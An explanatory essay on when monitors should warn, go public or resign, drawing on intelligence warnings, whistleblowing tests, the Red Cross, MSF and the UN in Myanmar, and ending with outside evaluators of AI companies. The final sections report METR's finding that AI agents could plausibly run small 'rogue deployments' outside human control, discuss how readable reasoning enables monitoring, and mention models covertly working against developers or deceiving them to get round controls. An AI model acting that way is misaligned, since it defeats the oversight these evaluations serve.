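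A State Department spokesman had already said that the United States "had no advanced knowledge" of Khashoggi's disappearance. The plaintiffs argued that this statement had ended the government's secrecy on the subject. The Justice Department's *Knight First Amendment Inst. at Columbia University v. CIA* (2020) reports the trial judge's answer that one agency's statement does not bind another, and that a general remark to the press is different from confirming or denying that an agency held credible and specific information about a threat.

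An appeals court agreed in August 2021. The judges thought either answer would help America's adversaries, according to The Hill's *Appeals court says intelligence agencies not required to confirm existence*. If the agencies said they had records, the Saudis and others could infer whom the agencies were watching and perhaps how, while saying they had none would reveal a "blind spot".

Human Rights Watch (2020) argued in a brief that such refusals prevent courts or the public from knowing whether the agencies are meeting their duty. That seems right, even if the judges were also right about the danger. The public still does not know whether any agency had information good enough to trigger the duty, or whether an officer waived it. Directive 191 requires agencies to record these decisions, but only people with access to the secrets can check those records. An inspector general or a congressional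 committee could do so without publishing anything, and this is probably the only sort of enforcement that can work for secret monitors.

### Warnings to Iran and Russia

On 3 January 2024, two suicide bombers attacked a ceremony in the Iranian city of Kerman. The crowd was marking the anniversary of the US drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Berman (2024), in *US reportedly warned Iran ahead of deadly ISIS bombings*, puts the death toll at 84, while Associated Press' *US warned Iran that ISIS-K was preparing attack* (2024) puts it at 95. Three weeks later, American officials said that they had privately warned Iran beforehand, under the duty-to-warn policy, that the Islamic State group was planning an attack. As Bertrand notes in *US secretly warned Iran before ISIS terror attack*, the policy applies even to adversaries, and militias backed by Iran were attacking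 American troops at the time.

The headline of Iran International's *Iran Ignored US Warnings Of Impending ISIS Attack* (2024) goes further than the public evidence supports, and the outlet is hostile to the Iranian government. The evidence comes almost entirely from American officials, who had an interest in looking humane. According to CBS News' *Biden administration warned Iran before terror attack that killed over 80* (2024), the warning came a week before the bombings and rested on "actionable intelligence". The official whom Berman quotes said only that it concerned "a terrorist threat within Iranian borders". If the message was that vague, Iran could have believed it and still not known which gatherings to protect. If it named Kerman, the failure to prevent the attack looks much worse. ABC 17 News' *US warned Iran that ISIS-K was preparing attack* reported that Iranian state media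 did not acknowledge receiving the information.

The Iranian government also had a reason to disbelieve the warning, since it came from the country that had killed Soleimani, in the days before his memorial. The warning went to the authorities, which the directive allows because they were responsible for protecting the crowd. But the people at the ceremony had no chance to decide for themselves whether to attend.

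Two months later the United States warned the public as well. On 7 March 2024 its embassy in Moscow announced that extremists had imminent plans to attack large gatherings in the city, including concerts, and advised Americans to avoid crowds for the next 48 hours. American officials later said they had also told the Russian authorities privately. On 19 March President Vladimir Putin dismissed such Western warnings as blackmail intended to frighten Russians. Three days later, gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall just outside Moscow.

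Putin's remark probably made ordinary Russians less likely to avoid concerts, though it does not prove that his security services ignored the private warning. The embassy's public warning covered only two days, and the attack came two weeks later, so someone who followed it exactly could still have gone to the concert that night.

### Choosing the words and the messenger

The inspector has to decide how much to tell the traders. A detailed warning is easier to believe and to act on, but details can expose whoever supplied them. She can get round some of this by writing her own tearline, using only things that she has seen herself:

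> I inspect the depot for the ceasefire commission. The army has not let me in this week, so I cannot tell you that it is safe. Please do not trade beside it tomorrow. I will be back at five on Friday to tell you whether I have been inside.

Everything in this warning is true, and none of it points to the baker or his cousin. It includes instructions and, unlike the Moscow warning, a time for the next message. But it sounds less alarming than what she has heard, and some traders will not give up a day's income because an inspector missed an appointment. She could add that she is worried enough to stay away herself. If someone asks whether she has heard anything, she should say that she never discusses what people tell her, because a denial would be a lie that might get the questioner killed.

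She should also think about who delivers the message. If the traders distrust foreigners, they may be more willing to listen to the head of their association or the local doctor. Tehran might have taken the United States' warning more seriously if it had come through a government that Iran trusted. But messengers can be careless, and some are too close to the danger. In 1969 Tatiana Tarasoff's brother would have seemed an obvious person to ring, but he was sharing a flat with Poddar. A warner who uses a go-between should find out whether the message arrived, and using two who do not know each other is safer.

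Warners often do not know the names of the people at risk, but knowing the place and time of the danger is usually enough to warn them. The inspector cannot list everyone who will come to market, but she can speak to the stallholders on Wednesday evening, before a crowd gathers that might panic, and put a notice on the road. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the judges expected Albania to notify shipping in general, though it could not have known every ship that would pass. Warners can sometimes also find out who is at risk by making an effort. Poddar never named his victim, but Moore could still have identified her. A developer whose AI model has broken into a company's systems can often identify the company from the developer's own records.

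The hardest threat to warn people about is one with no name, place or date. Telling a whole country to beware of terrorists worries people without giving them anything to do, and makes them less willing to listen next time. The warner does better to take such information first to someone who might narrow it down, such as the police or another agency, and to go to the public once there is something people can avoid. If the attack may come before anyone can narrow it down, even a vague warning may be worth giving, provided the warner admits how little they know.

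## Going public, resigning or withdrawing

On Thursday half the traders stayed away, and nothing exploded. On Friday the army let the inspector into the depot, where she saw the leaking shells beside the stove. The commander told her he had nowhere else to put them. The chief inspector finally rang back and asked her not to spoil relations with the army. The traders cannot afford to lose another market day, so they will be back beside the wall next week. A journalist in the capital has offered to print whatever the inspector tells him.

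When the story had only one chance in twelve of being true, it was too weak to give to a newspaper, based on the figures used earlier. Now she has seen the shells, but she has other doubts about publishing. It may end the inspections and may not get the shells moved, and it would break her promise of secrecy more thoroughly than a quiet word with the stallholders did.

### De George's conditions

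The philosopher Richard De George developed the best-known test for going public while discussing the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture and burn in rear-end collisions. He was writing about engineers and other employees of large companies. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes the test as a "rule of thumb" in two stages. Employees *may* go public about a dangerous product if:

1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
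2. they have told their superiors about their concerns;
3. their immediate superiors have not satisfied them, and they have used up the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

An engineer *must* go public if two more things are true:

4. he has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that he is right and the company is wrong;
5. there is strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

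The inspector has told her superiors, but she has not approached the commissioners who run the ceasefire commission. A strict reading of the test forbids her from calling the journalist until she does, which is a bad result if the commissioners don't meet for another month. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* gives a softer version, which requires her to use only as many internal procedures as are reasonable given the danger to others and her own safety. Under this version, she could email the commissioners tonight and give them until Tuesday to respond.

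The test also needs adapting for someone outside the organisation causing the danger. Oxford University Press defines a whistleblower as someone who reveals the wrongdoing of an organisation they belong to. External monitors have two sets of internal channels, their own employer's and those of the party in control. They should normally try both, unless telling the party in control would itself be dangerous, as with a militia's hidden weapons.

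### Too much proof, and too much hope

Critics of De George object that people in danger may have to wait a long time for documented evidence. The party in control often holds the documents, so it can prevent an obligation from arising by withholding them or banning cameras. The inspector, for example, has no photographs because the army does not allow them. The standard of proof also stays the same whether the hazard threatens two people or two hundred, although weaker evidence should be enough when more lives are at stake. TU Delft's version helps a little, since the whistleblower only needs access to convincing evidence and does not have to hold it already.

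The conditions for *permission* do not mention evidence. They require that the product will in fact do serious harm. An engineer who sincerely believes a false rumour and exhausts every channel has not met this condition, but he has no way of knowing that. So the test seems too demanding about when he must speak, and it gives him too little guidance about when he may.

De George's demand for strong evidence that going public will succeed is harder to defend, because hardly anyone can predict what a newspaper story will do. It would also remove the obligation to go public when the party in control is most stubborn, which is when people most need outside help. His test comes close to letting an engineer use futility as an excuse, which the International Court of Justice did not let Serbia do.

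TU Delft's version requires only good reason to believe that disclosure will probably prevent the harm without unreasonable sacrifice. This still excludes cases where disclosure is unlikely to work but could save many people. If the newspaper story had a 5 per cent chance of saving 200 people, it would save 10 lives on average, yet neither version would oblige the inspector to speak. Most people would think saving 10 people for certain well worth an unpleasant phone call.

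De George has a reasonable motive for setting such strict conditions, since whistleblowers often lose their careers and it seems harsh to require that sacrifice when it would achieve nothing. Bouville (2008), in *Whistle-Blowing and Morality*, suggests that retaliation against whistleblowers is so dreadful that moral theories have to leave them a way out of the duty to speak. De George's defenders also say that his conditions are sufficient for an obligation, not necessary. On that reading, an engineer who meets all five must speak, but one who lacks documents or a good chance of success may still have a duty on some other ground, such as his own complicity.

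A monitor should have less excuse than an employee for not going public. The inspector could lose a posting and some friends, but she has not spent twenty years at the army's depot and does not depend on it for a pension. It would make more sense to ask whether the chance of success, multiplied by the harm she might prevent, justifies what she and others would lose if she went public.

### The Red Cross keeps a confidence

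The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) visits prisoners and helps victims of war. Its staff see a great deal that governments would like to hide, and governments let them in largely because they don't talk about it. The ICRC has had to decide in advance how to respond when its staff find violations of the laws of war, and *Action by the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2005) sets out its policy.

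The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) begins with confidential talks, usually with the officials directly responsible, though it may go higher depending on the violation. It says years of experience have shown that officials speak more frankly in private and are more willing to look for solutions. It also expects officials to respect this confidentiality, so a government may not publish favorable excerpts from a prison report.

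If the talks fail, ICRC staff may discreetly ask others to help, mainly governments that have influence over the offender. Staff share only as much confidential information as is strictly necessary, and only with people they have every reason to expect will keep it confidential.

A monitor can go further and complain publicly about the talks themselves. The ICRC may announce that a government is not responding properly to its recommendations, without giving details of the abuses or the recommendations. It does this partly to stop outsiders from taking its silence as approval. Similarly, an inspector could announce that the army has ignored her safety recommendations at a depot, without saying what she saw there.

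Finally, the ICRC may publicly condemn the violations, but only if:

1. they are major, and repeated or likely to be repeated;
2. its delegates saw them, or reliable and verifiable sources have established that they happened and how extensive they were;
3. confidential talks, and any approach to third parties, have failed to end them;
4. publicity is in the interest of the people affected or threatened.

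These conditions resemble De George's, except that the ICRC doesn't have to show that publicity will work. Publicity must instead be in the victims' interest, in both the short and long term. The guidelines add that the ICRC's responsibility is greater when its staff witness something particularly serious that the public doesn't know about. But they only reserve a right to condemn, so the ICRC can stay silent without breaking its own rules even when a case meets all four conditions.

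The ICRC's confidentiality is also conditional on the authorities' commitment to take account of its recommendations and on the private talks doing some good. The inspector promised secrecy unconditionally, which was probably a mistake. She could have offered to keep quiet for as long as the army dealt with what she reported.

### Myanmar in 2007

The ICRC used both of its public measures in Myanmar, then under military rule. By 2007 it could no longer monitor prisons there or help civilians in the border areas where the army was fighting. In March it spoke publicly about the breakdown of its talks with the government but did not yet denounce the abuses. On 29 June, in the ICRC's *Myanmar* (2007), the organization's president, Jakob Kellenberger, denounced major and repeated violations against civilians and detainees and demanded that the government end them.

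Kellenberger explained that the ICRC had raised the abuses repeatedly and the authorities had failed to stop them. The Irish Times' *Red Cross committee denounces abuses in Myanmar* lists five earlier occasions when the ICRC had publicly aired concerns, about one every five or six years: Rhodesia in 1979, the Iran–Iraq war in 1987, Bosnia in 1992, Rwanda in 1994, and the route of Israel's West Bank barrier in 2004.

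The government did not expel the ICRC. In an interview published by ReliefWeb later that year, the organisation said it was still in Myanmar with a "significantly smaller set-up". It had its main office in Yangon, another in Mandalay and an orthopaedic centre in Hpa-an, and was helping families visit detained relatives. It had already been closing offices before Kellenberger's speech, so the speech cannot fairly be blamed for the reduction. There is also little sign that the speech improved anything. ICRC delegates returned to the prisons only in 2013, after the generals had begun political reforms.

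Myanmar was a comparatively easy case because the ICRC had lost most of the access that its silence was meant to protect. The decision is harder when a monitor still has a lot to lose, as the ICRC did in October 1942. That month its members discussed a public appeal that would have touched on the deportation of civilians in Nazi-occupied Europe, and decided against it, partly to protect the organisation's work for prisoners of war. That work was valuable and the appeal might well have achieved nothing, but the ICRC has since acknowledged its silence about the Holocaust as a grave failure.

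### Médecins Sans Frontières speaks out

French doctors and journalists founded the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in 1971. Some of the doctors had worked for the Red Cross during Nigeria's civil war and had come to think that a doctor who sees atrocities should be free to describe them. MSF calls this *témoignage*, or bearing witness, and regards it as part of its work. It does not denounce everything its staff see, but it has no general rule of confidentiality.

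In 1985, Ethiopia's government expelled the French section of Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) for publicly accusing the government of using famine relief to force people to resettle in the south, where many were dying. Ethiopia paused the resettlement early the next year, but Western donors had also been objecting, so nobody can say how much MSF's accusation contributed.

Going public has had worse consequences for MSF's patients. In January 2014, MSF confirmed that it had treated 22 wounded people near a village in Rakhine, in western Myanmar, where the UN believed that a mob and police had killed Rohingya villagers. MSF did not accuse anyone, but the government denied that there had been any killings and ordered it to stop work. MSF could not restart its clinics in Rakhine until almost the end of the year, and many people there had no other doctor.

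From the Red Cross's point of view, MSF had lost ten months of medical care for one press statement. Officials may also stop being frank with an organisation known for speaking out, or never let it into the prisons at all. MSF replies that an organisation that will not speak out loses the ability to apply outside pressure, and may help a government look humane while the killing goes on. Accepting the Nobel Peace Prize for MSF in 1999, James Orbinski said that "silence can certainly kill", though he admitted that words may not always save lives.

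The ICRC's and MSF's practices differ partly because the organizations do different jobs. The ICRC needs a government's permission to enter its prisons, and if the government bars its delegates, they can do very little for the people inside. MSF's doctors can sometimes treat the same population across a border. In late 2017 MSF surveyed Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh and, without needing access to their villages in Myanmar, estimated that at least 6,700 people had died violently there in a single month.

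A country benefits from having both kinds of organisation, provided that each knows what the other is doing. But if the ICRC is the only witness, it cannot pass what it saw to MSF to publish, because its rules allow it to share information only with people who will keep it confidential.

### The UN in Myanmar

In the years before the Myanmar army's attacks on the Rohingya in 2017, UN staff in the country disagreed about whether to speak publicly and worked against one another. Human rights staff wanted the UN to speak openly about the treatment of the Rohingya, while its senior official in the country discouraged public criticism.

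In 2019 Secretary-General António Guterres asked Gert Rosenthal, a former foreign minister of Guatemala, to review the UN's involvement in Myanmar from 2010 to 2018. Rosenthal found that senior officials in New York could not agree on whether to press Myanmar publicly or rely on quiet diplomacy, and that the UN followed a fragmented strategy when it needed a common plan. The Irrawaddy, a Myanmar news outlet, quotes his conclusion that responsibility was collective and that this was "a systemic failure of the United Nations".

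He did not reject quiet diplomacy altogether. It can work alongside public criticism if someone decides who says what, and when. A diplomat can privately tell a general that a damaging statement will come out on Friday unless the army lets aid through. In Myanmar nobody had decided this, so the government could listen to the officials it liked and wait for the others to lose the argument in New York. The UN got the drawbacks of both approaches, because its critics annoyed the government and its diplomats could not promise that the criticism would stop.

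In a letter published by Human Rights Watch (2019), sixteen organisations responded that the review described the UN's failure to stop or reduce the violence "or even draw attention to" it. The last failure is the most relevant to a monitor, since drawing attention to violence requires no power over the army. Some of the same groups had called for an inquiry to draw lessons and ensure accountability. A finding of collective responsibility helps more with the lessons than with accountability, because it does not require any particular official to explain why he advised against speaking.

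Speaking out might have achieved nothing, because China and Russia were shielding Myanmar in the Security Council and the army may have been willing to endure any criticism. But staying silent did not preserve much access either, since Myanmar stopped most UN aid work in northern Rakhine as soon as the worst violence began in August 2017.

### What access is worth

A defender of silence can put the case like this:

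1. If the monitor goes public, the party in control will expel it.
2. If it stays, it will prevent more harm than disclosure would prevent now.
3. A monitor should do whatever prevents more harm.
4. So it should keep quiet.

This is a good argument when its second premise is true. Suppose a newspaper story would get the leaking shells moved and save 10 people on average, but the army would then bar the inspector from all its depots. If she stays, she can keep privately persuading commanders at thirty other depots to repair roofs and move stoves, which will save 20 people over the next ten years. Staying silent then saves more people than publishing, though it is hard on the traders, who run the risk so that strangers elsewhere will be safer. She should at least keep warning the traders and pressing the commander.

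Now suppose that commanders usually ignore her, and her private requests will save only one person in ten years. She still thinks she should stay, because she expects to find a worse hazard near the end of that time, and exposing it would save 15 people. She counts 16 lives saved by staying, so she keeps quiet about the shells.

Ten years later she finds the worse hazard. The army has renewed the inspections, so she again expects to save one life through private requests over the next ten years, and 15 more through a later scandal. That total of 16 exceeds the 15 she could save by speaking out today, so she keeps quiet again. If she reasons this way for thirty years, she will save 3 people, when she could have saved 10 at the start.

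She is wrong to count lives she could save only by speaking out, because her own reasoning will always stop her from doing so. Access is worth 16 to an inspector who will use it to expose the next hazard, but only 1 to an inspector who never will. A monitor can guard against this mistake by writing down in advance what kind of hazard would justify losing access, and showing the note to a colleague who will hold her to it. If she can't think of one, she should count only what her private work achieves.

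The argument also assumes that expulsion is certain. Let D be the number of people disclosure would save, A the number her quiet work would save if she stayed, and e the chance that disclosure ends her access. She should publish if

D > e × A

With D at 10 and A at 20, she should keep quiet if she thinks the chance of expulsion is above 50 percent, and publish if she thinks it is below. Governments do not always expel critics. In January 1999 William Walker, the head of an international mission monitoring a ceasefire in Kosovo, publicly accused Serbian forces of massacring about 45 people in the village of Račak. Yugoslavia ordered him to leave within 48 hours, then suspended the order under international pressure. The mission stayed until March, when it left before NATO began bombing.

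The size of A also depends on what the army expects her to do. A commander has little reason to listen when she privately asks for the stove to be moved, unless the commander thinks she might go public. The ICRC can keep confidences and still have influence partly because it has published the conditions under which it will break them.

A monitor is badly placed to estimate any of these numbers itself, because its staff like their work, believe in it, and would lose their jobs if the mission closed. Someone outside the mission should check the estimates, ideally someone with no financial stake in the result.

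### When someone overrules an engineer

When someone overrules an engineer's judgement in circumstances that endanger life or property, the code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American body, requires the engineer to notify their employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate", which might be a building inspector or a safety regulator. The rule does not require engineers to go to the press. Unlike De George's test, it also does not require them to have documents or to have strong evidence that the authority will act.

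In Case 89-7, the society's Board of Ethical Review applied the code to a hazard outside an engineer's assignment. An owner selling an old apartment building hired the engineer to check its structure, and they agreed to keep the report confidential. The structure was sound, but the owner mentioned that the electrical and mechanical systems violated the building codes. The engineer was not an expert in either, but he realised that the faults could injure the tenants and told the owner so. He mentioned the conversation briefly in his report and told no one else.

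The board held that the engineer had acted unethically by not reporting the violations to the public authorities. Neither the confidentiality agreement nor the limits of his assignment excused him. An officer who hears about a ship's ammonium nitrate while looking for weapons is in a similar position. The engineer's case is harder in one respect, because he had seen nothing himself and had only the owner's word.

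The board's opinions are advice to a profession, and the society cannot order a city to rewire a building. The rule also assumes that an appropriate authority exists. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching in the cold, but their managers overruled them. NASA, the obvious authority, was also the customer and impatient to launch. According to Santa Clara University, Roger Boisjoly and another engineer, Powers, could do nothing effective without violating what they saw as their obligations to their employers. Boisjoly's company later treated him as a traitor and put him on permanent leave for speaking publicly about its part in the disaster.

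The depot inspector has a similar problem, because the government that ought to regulate the depot also runs the army. The appropriate authority for her might be the states that guarantee the ceasefire. They have influence over the government and can keep a secret, so they are a better next step than the journalist if they can act before the market.

### Leaving

A quiet resignation would end the inspector's part in reassuring the traders, but it would do nothing about the shells. The village would also lose one of the few people who knew about them and was willing to keep pressing the commander, and her successor may be someone the army likes better.

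Aicha Elbasri's resignation from the Darfur mission changed little until she gave mission documents to a journalist. Anwar Malek, an Algerian observer, went public as he left the Arab League's mission in Syria in January 2012, telling Al Jazeera that it was a farce. The mission was supposed to check whether the government was keeping a promise to stop attacking protesters. The mission's head replied that Malek had been ill and had hardly left his hotel. Later that month the Gulf states withdrew their observers and the League suspended the mission. The government could no longer point to the observers as proof of its good faith, but the killing continued and fewer outsiders were there to see it. The dispute over Malek's account is also a reason for anyone who plans to resign in protest to keep dated notes of where they went and what they saw.

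A whole organisation can also withdraw. In late 1994 the leaders of the Rwandan genocide controlled refugee camps in Zaire and were diverting aid to rebuild their forces. MSF's French section left in protest and said why. Other MSF sections stayed for some months to treat patients and push for changes, then left. The French section had stopped helping the killers, but the refugees still needed doctors, and the killers ran the camps until war broke up the camps two years later. Leaving was defensible because MSF's aid was contributing to the harm. Withdrawal would be a much weaker response to leaking shells, because inspectors do not supply the shells.

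When an auditor leaves a listed company, American law requires the company to announce the change within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the auditor over the accounts. The company must also ask the auditor to write to the regulator saying whether the company's description is accurate. An auditor that resigns over a dispute therefore leaves a public record, even if it would prefer to go quietly.

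A ceasefire commission could adopt the same rule for its inspectors and send a copy of each letter to the guarantor states. Without such a rule, the inspector has to make her own arrangements. Before she leaves, she should give her successor her notes on the shells, the dates on which she reported them, and the names of the people who did not act. She also has to tell the traders that she is leaving, because they are used to seeing her car every month and may take some time to notice that it has stopped coming.

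## What outside evaluators of AI systems may see and say

The depot inspector had a commission that both sides in a war had accepted. An outside evaluator of an AI company's systems usually has only a contract with the company. The contract specifies which models the evaluator may test, which documents and staff it may consult, and what it may publish. The company that controls the systems therefore helps to write the evaluator's mandate.

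Dependence on permission is clearest for private organisations such as METR, which developers invite in. Government institutes have more standing, but they can depend on permission too. Britain's AI Security Institute tests new models, many of them American. Reuters' *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* mentions that in October 2026 the Trump administration lifted a block on American developers giving the institute early access. While the block lasted, the US government decided which American models British officials could test before release.

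Independent researchers work without a developer's invitation, but they accept its terms of service when they open an account. Researchers who called for a safe harbour in 2024 complained that companies' policies ban certain kinds of testing, according to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*.

A researcher can avoid making promises by testing a model that anyone can download. METR's *Featured Research* labels most of its evaluations "Partnership" and its tests of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen "No company involvement". METR needed nobody's approval to publish those results. But downloading a model does not show how the company uses it internally or whether anyone is monitoring it, and some of the most serious hazards may arise from that internal use.

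### METR's early tests

In early 2023, when METR was still part of another non-profit, it tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. It did not have the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI eventually released. METR worked under non-disclosure agreements and later said that it had no "right or responsibility to disclose" its findings to anyone outside the companies. If the tests had revealed a serious hazard, METR could have told the developer, but telling anyone else would have broken the agreements.

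Some people nevertheless took METR for an auditor that would speak up if it found something alarming. METR said publicly that it had not audited either model and was not providing meaningful oversight. By the argument from reliance, monitors should make this kind of correction, which is like posting a notice in the market that the observers do not check ammunition. METR's statement made the public less likely to misread its silence, though it gave them no information about the models.

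By February 2026 METR had a confidentiality policy that, as METR describes it, sorts information into six levels and allows only the researchers directly involved to know about an unreleased model. These researchers refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews.

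Under METR's policy, staff should not use non-public information when commenting on developers. A researcher may say that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends. But she should not say that no developer has a model close to being able to do a certain task, except in an official METR communication. If she has seen an unreleased model, she knows whether that is true, and colleagues at other companies may draw conclusions from her saying it. Staff should also avoid confirming that METR does *not* have access to something. American intelligence agencies refuse to confirm or deny that they have records for much the same reason.

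Under METR's policy, a researcher who discovers a hazard in an unreleased model has to raise it through METR instead of telling a journalist. That is reasonable as long as METR acts on the report. METR's public account of the policy describes no exception for cases where METR ignores a serious hazard, though the full policy may contain one.

### The Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which assessed whether AI agents used inside AI companies might escape human control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an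 active investigation by the company. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The project depended on negotiated agreements, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on them. METR gave each company a private report. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence went into the public report, but METR says they "had no editorial control".

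A company could withhold the transcript that had led METR to a conclusion, but could not change the conclusion. This is a good compromise for warning people, who can act on a conclusion without seeing all the evidence. It works less well for other scientists who want to check whether METR is right, since they may need the missing evidence.

METR also disagreed with a participant in public. That same month, it reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report on AI that speeds up AI research, and wrote that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). Anthropic had surveyed people about their use of its model, and METR objected that the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing made it weak evidence about the overall risk.

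### Anthropic's three tiers

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies and publish their key findings "without editorial control". On 15 October the company announced that six METR employees had company laptops, desks and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Reuters reported that Anthropic was developing three tiers of access:

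| Tier | What evaluators see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| One | What they need for a narrowly scoped investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Two | More information | Their findings without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public |
| Three | Roughly what an employee sees | Much the same as in tier two |

METR is in tier three. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in tier one and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication rights afterwards.

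Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says that Anthropic may require limited redactions in areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and "certain model architecture details". METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

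METR was commenting on Anthropic's redactions before this agreement. For a review in March 2026, Anthropic let it read the unredacted version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) then assessed the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them. A monitor with this access can tell readers, who could otherwise only guess, whether a redaction is more likely to hide a customer's name or a serious hazard, without revealing confidential information.

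This safeguard works only for information the monitor has seen. Reuters reports that model architecture remains off limits to METR, while CNA's account suggests that only some details are subject to redaction. The difference matters because architecture can determine whether monitoring works. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets people and software read it. METR's May assessment found that monitoring this reasoning was likely to work, partly because the companies' architectures did not allow long chains of unwritten reasoning. If a later model could reason this way without writing it out, and METR was not allowed to learn this, METR would not know there was a redaction to object to.

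### What the companies had asked for

Two days before the announcement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that the negotiations had begun on much stricter terms. Two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One of the sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October.

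Anthropic answered that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The two sources were anonymous, so it is hard to know exactly what the companies demanded. But Anthropic openly kept an approval right for tier one, so the dispute is about how widely it wanted to apply that right.

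AI companies have trade secrets to protect. An evaluator who spends a month inside one developer and the next inside a rival could carry valuable ideas across without meaning to. Reuters says the companies discussed stopping evaluators from working at two developers at once, and having company employees watch them work. The first measure would make it harder to notice that two companies have the same problem. The second would discourage employees from telling evaluators things in confidence.

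A public letter in September, which more than 200 researchers have signed, asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. METR published its own proposed terms on 14 October. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and the prompt publication of assessments, and to let readers know what evaluators could not see and what the company had redacted.

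### How an approval right distorts the evidence

If developers have the right to approve publication, the published reports can mislead readers even when every one is accurate. Suppose developers commission 100 assessments, 20 of them find a serious hazard, and the developers block those 20. Someone who reads the other 80 will conclude that evaluators never find anything serious.

The distortion shrinks if everyone knows which assessments took place. Suppose the developers also block 10 harmless reports to protect trade secrets, leaving 70 published and 30 missing. A reader who knows that 100 assessments began can tell that 30 reports are missing. If she also knows roughly how often developers block harmless reports, she will put the chance that a missing report concerns a serious hazard at about two in three, compared with one in five for an assessment chosen at random. Developers with harmless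 reports would then have a reason to publish them, which would make the reports still missing look even worse.

An evaluator that has to accept a developer's right to approve what it publishes should ask to announce the assessment before it starts. The announcement can be one sentence that names the developer, the subject and the expected date of the report. It reveals no secrets, and it prevents the developer from hiding that the assessment took place.

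### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will study whether selected models, including unreleased ones, could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
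- Goodfire will analyse models during training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish what it finds.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests that OpenAI runs on its models' alignment after their main training.

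Depending on the project, assessors may get source code, training data, unfinished versions of models and conversations with staff. That is far more than METR had in 2023. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of partners but says the programme does not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

The restrictions on talking to staff are the most worrying for anyone looking for hazards. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack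 messages.

The employee who most needs to speak to Apollo may be someone OpenAI would not have chosen. If Apollo must tell OpenAI about her before they talk, she may decide to say nothing. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and can get a statement from the company about things they have learned informally. Such a statement helps to confirm a rumour but does not protect the person who started it.

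OpenAI also pointed out that this kind of assessment has no standards yet. The White House accord that Altman and other executives signed in September 2026 called for independent evaluation but did not specify how it should work.

### The duty to disclose in American law

A contract could matter less if the law required disclosure. In September 2026 CNA reported that the United States has no broad federal requirement for developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Listed companies must tell investors about a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and all 50 states require notice when certain personal data leaks. But when a test reveals alarming behaviour, both the developer and the evaluator who ran the test may have no clear federal duty to tell anyone.

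California has gone further with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. *Trust but Verify* (Scott Singer and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while giving government bodies the power to check their claims.

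The definition of an incident leaves out much of what evaluators discover. It covers a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls, when this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but not deception in a test designed to bring it out. The exclusion makes sense, because otherwise every successful test would produce an emergency report. But it also means that METR could find the best evidence yet that a model is dangerous without anyone having to report an incident. The developer might have to mention the finding in its published risk assessment, but that could come much later.

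SB 53 requires the emergency office to accept incident reports from members of the public, so an evaluator may report an incident but does not have to. The 2025 texts of two other Californian bills dealt more directly with people who check AI systems. Under SB 813, the attorney general would choose private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would help developers defend themselves against injury claims. AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also take complaints about their misconduct. Enrolment might help the state identify bad auditors, but it would not in itself require them to disclose hazards.

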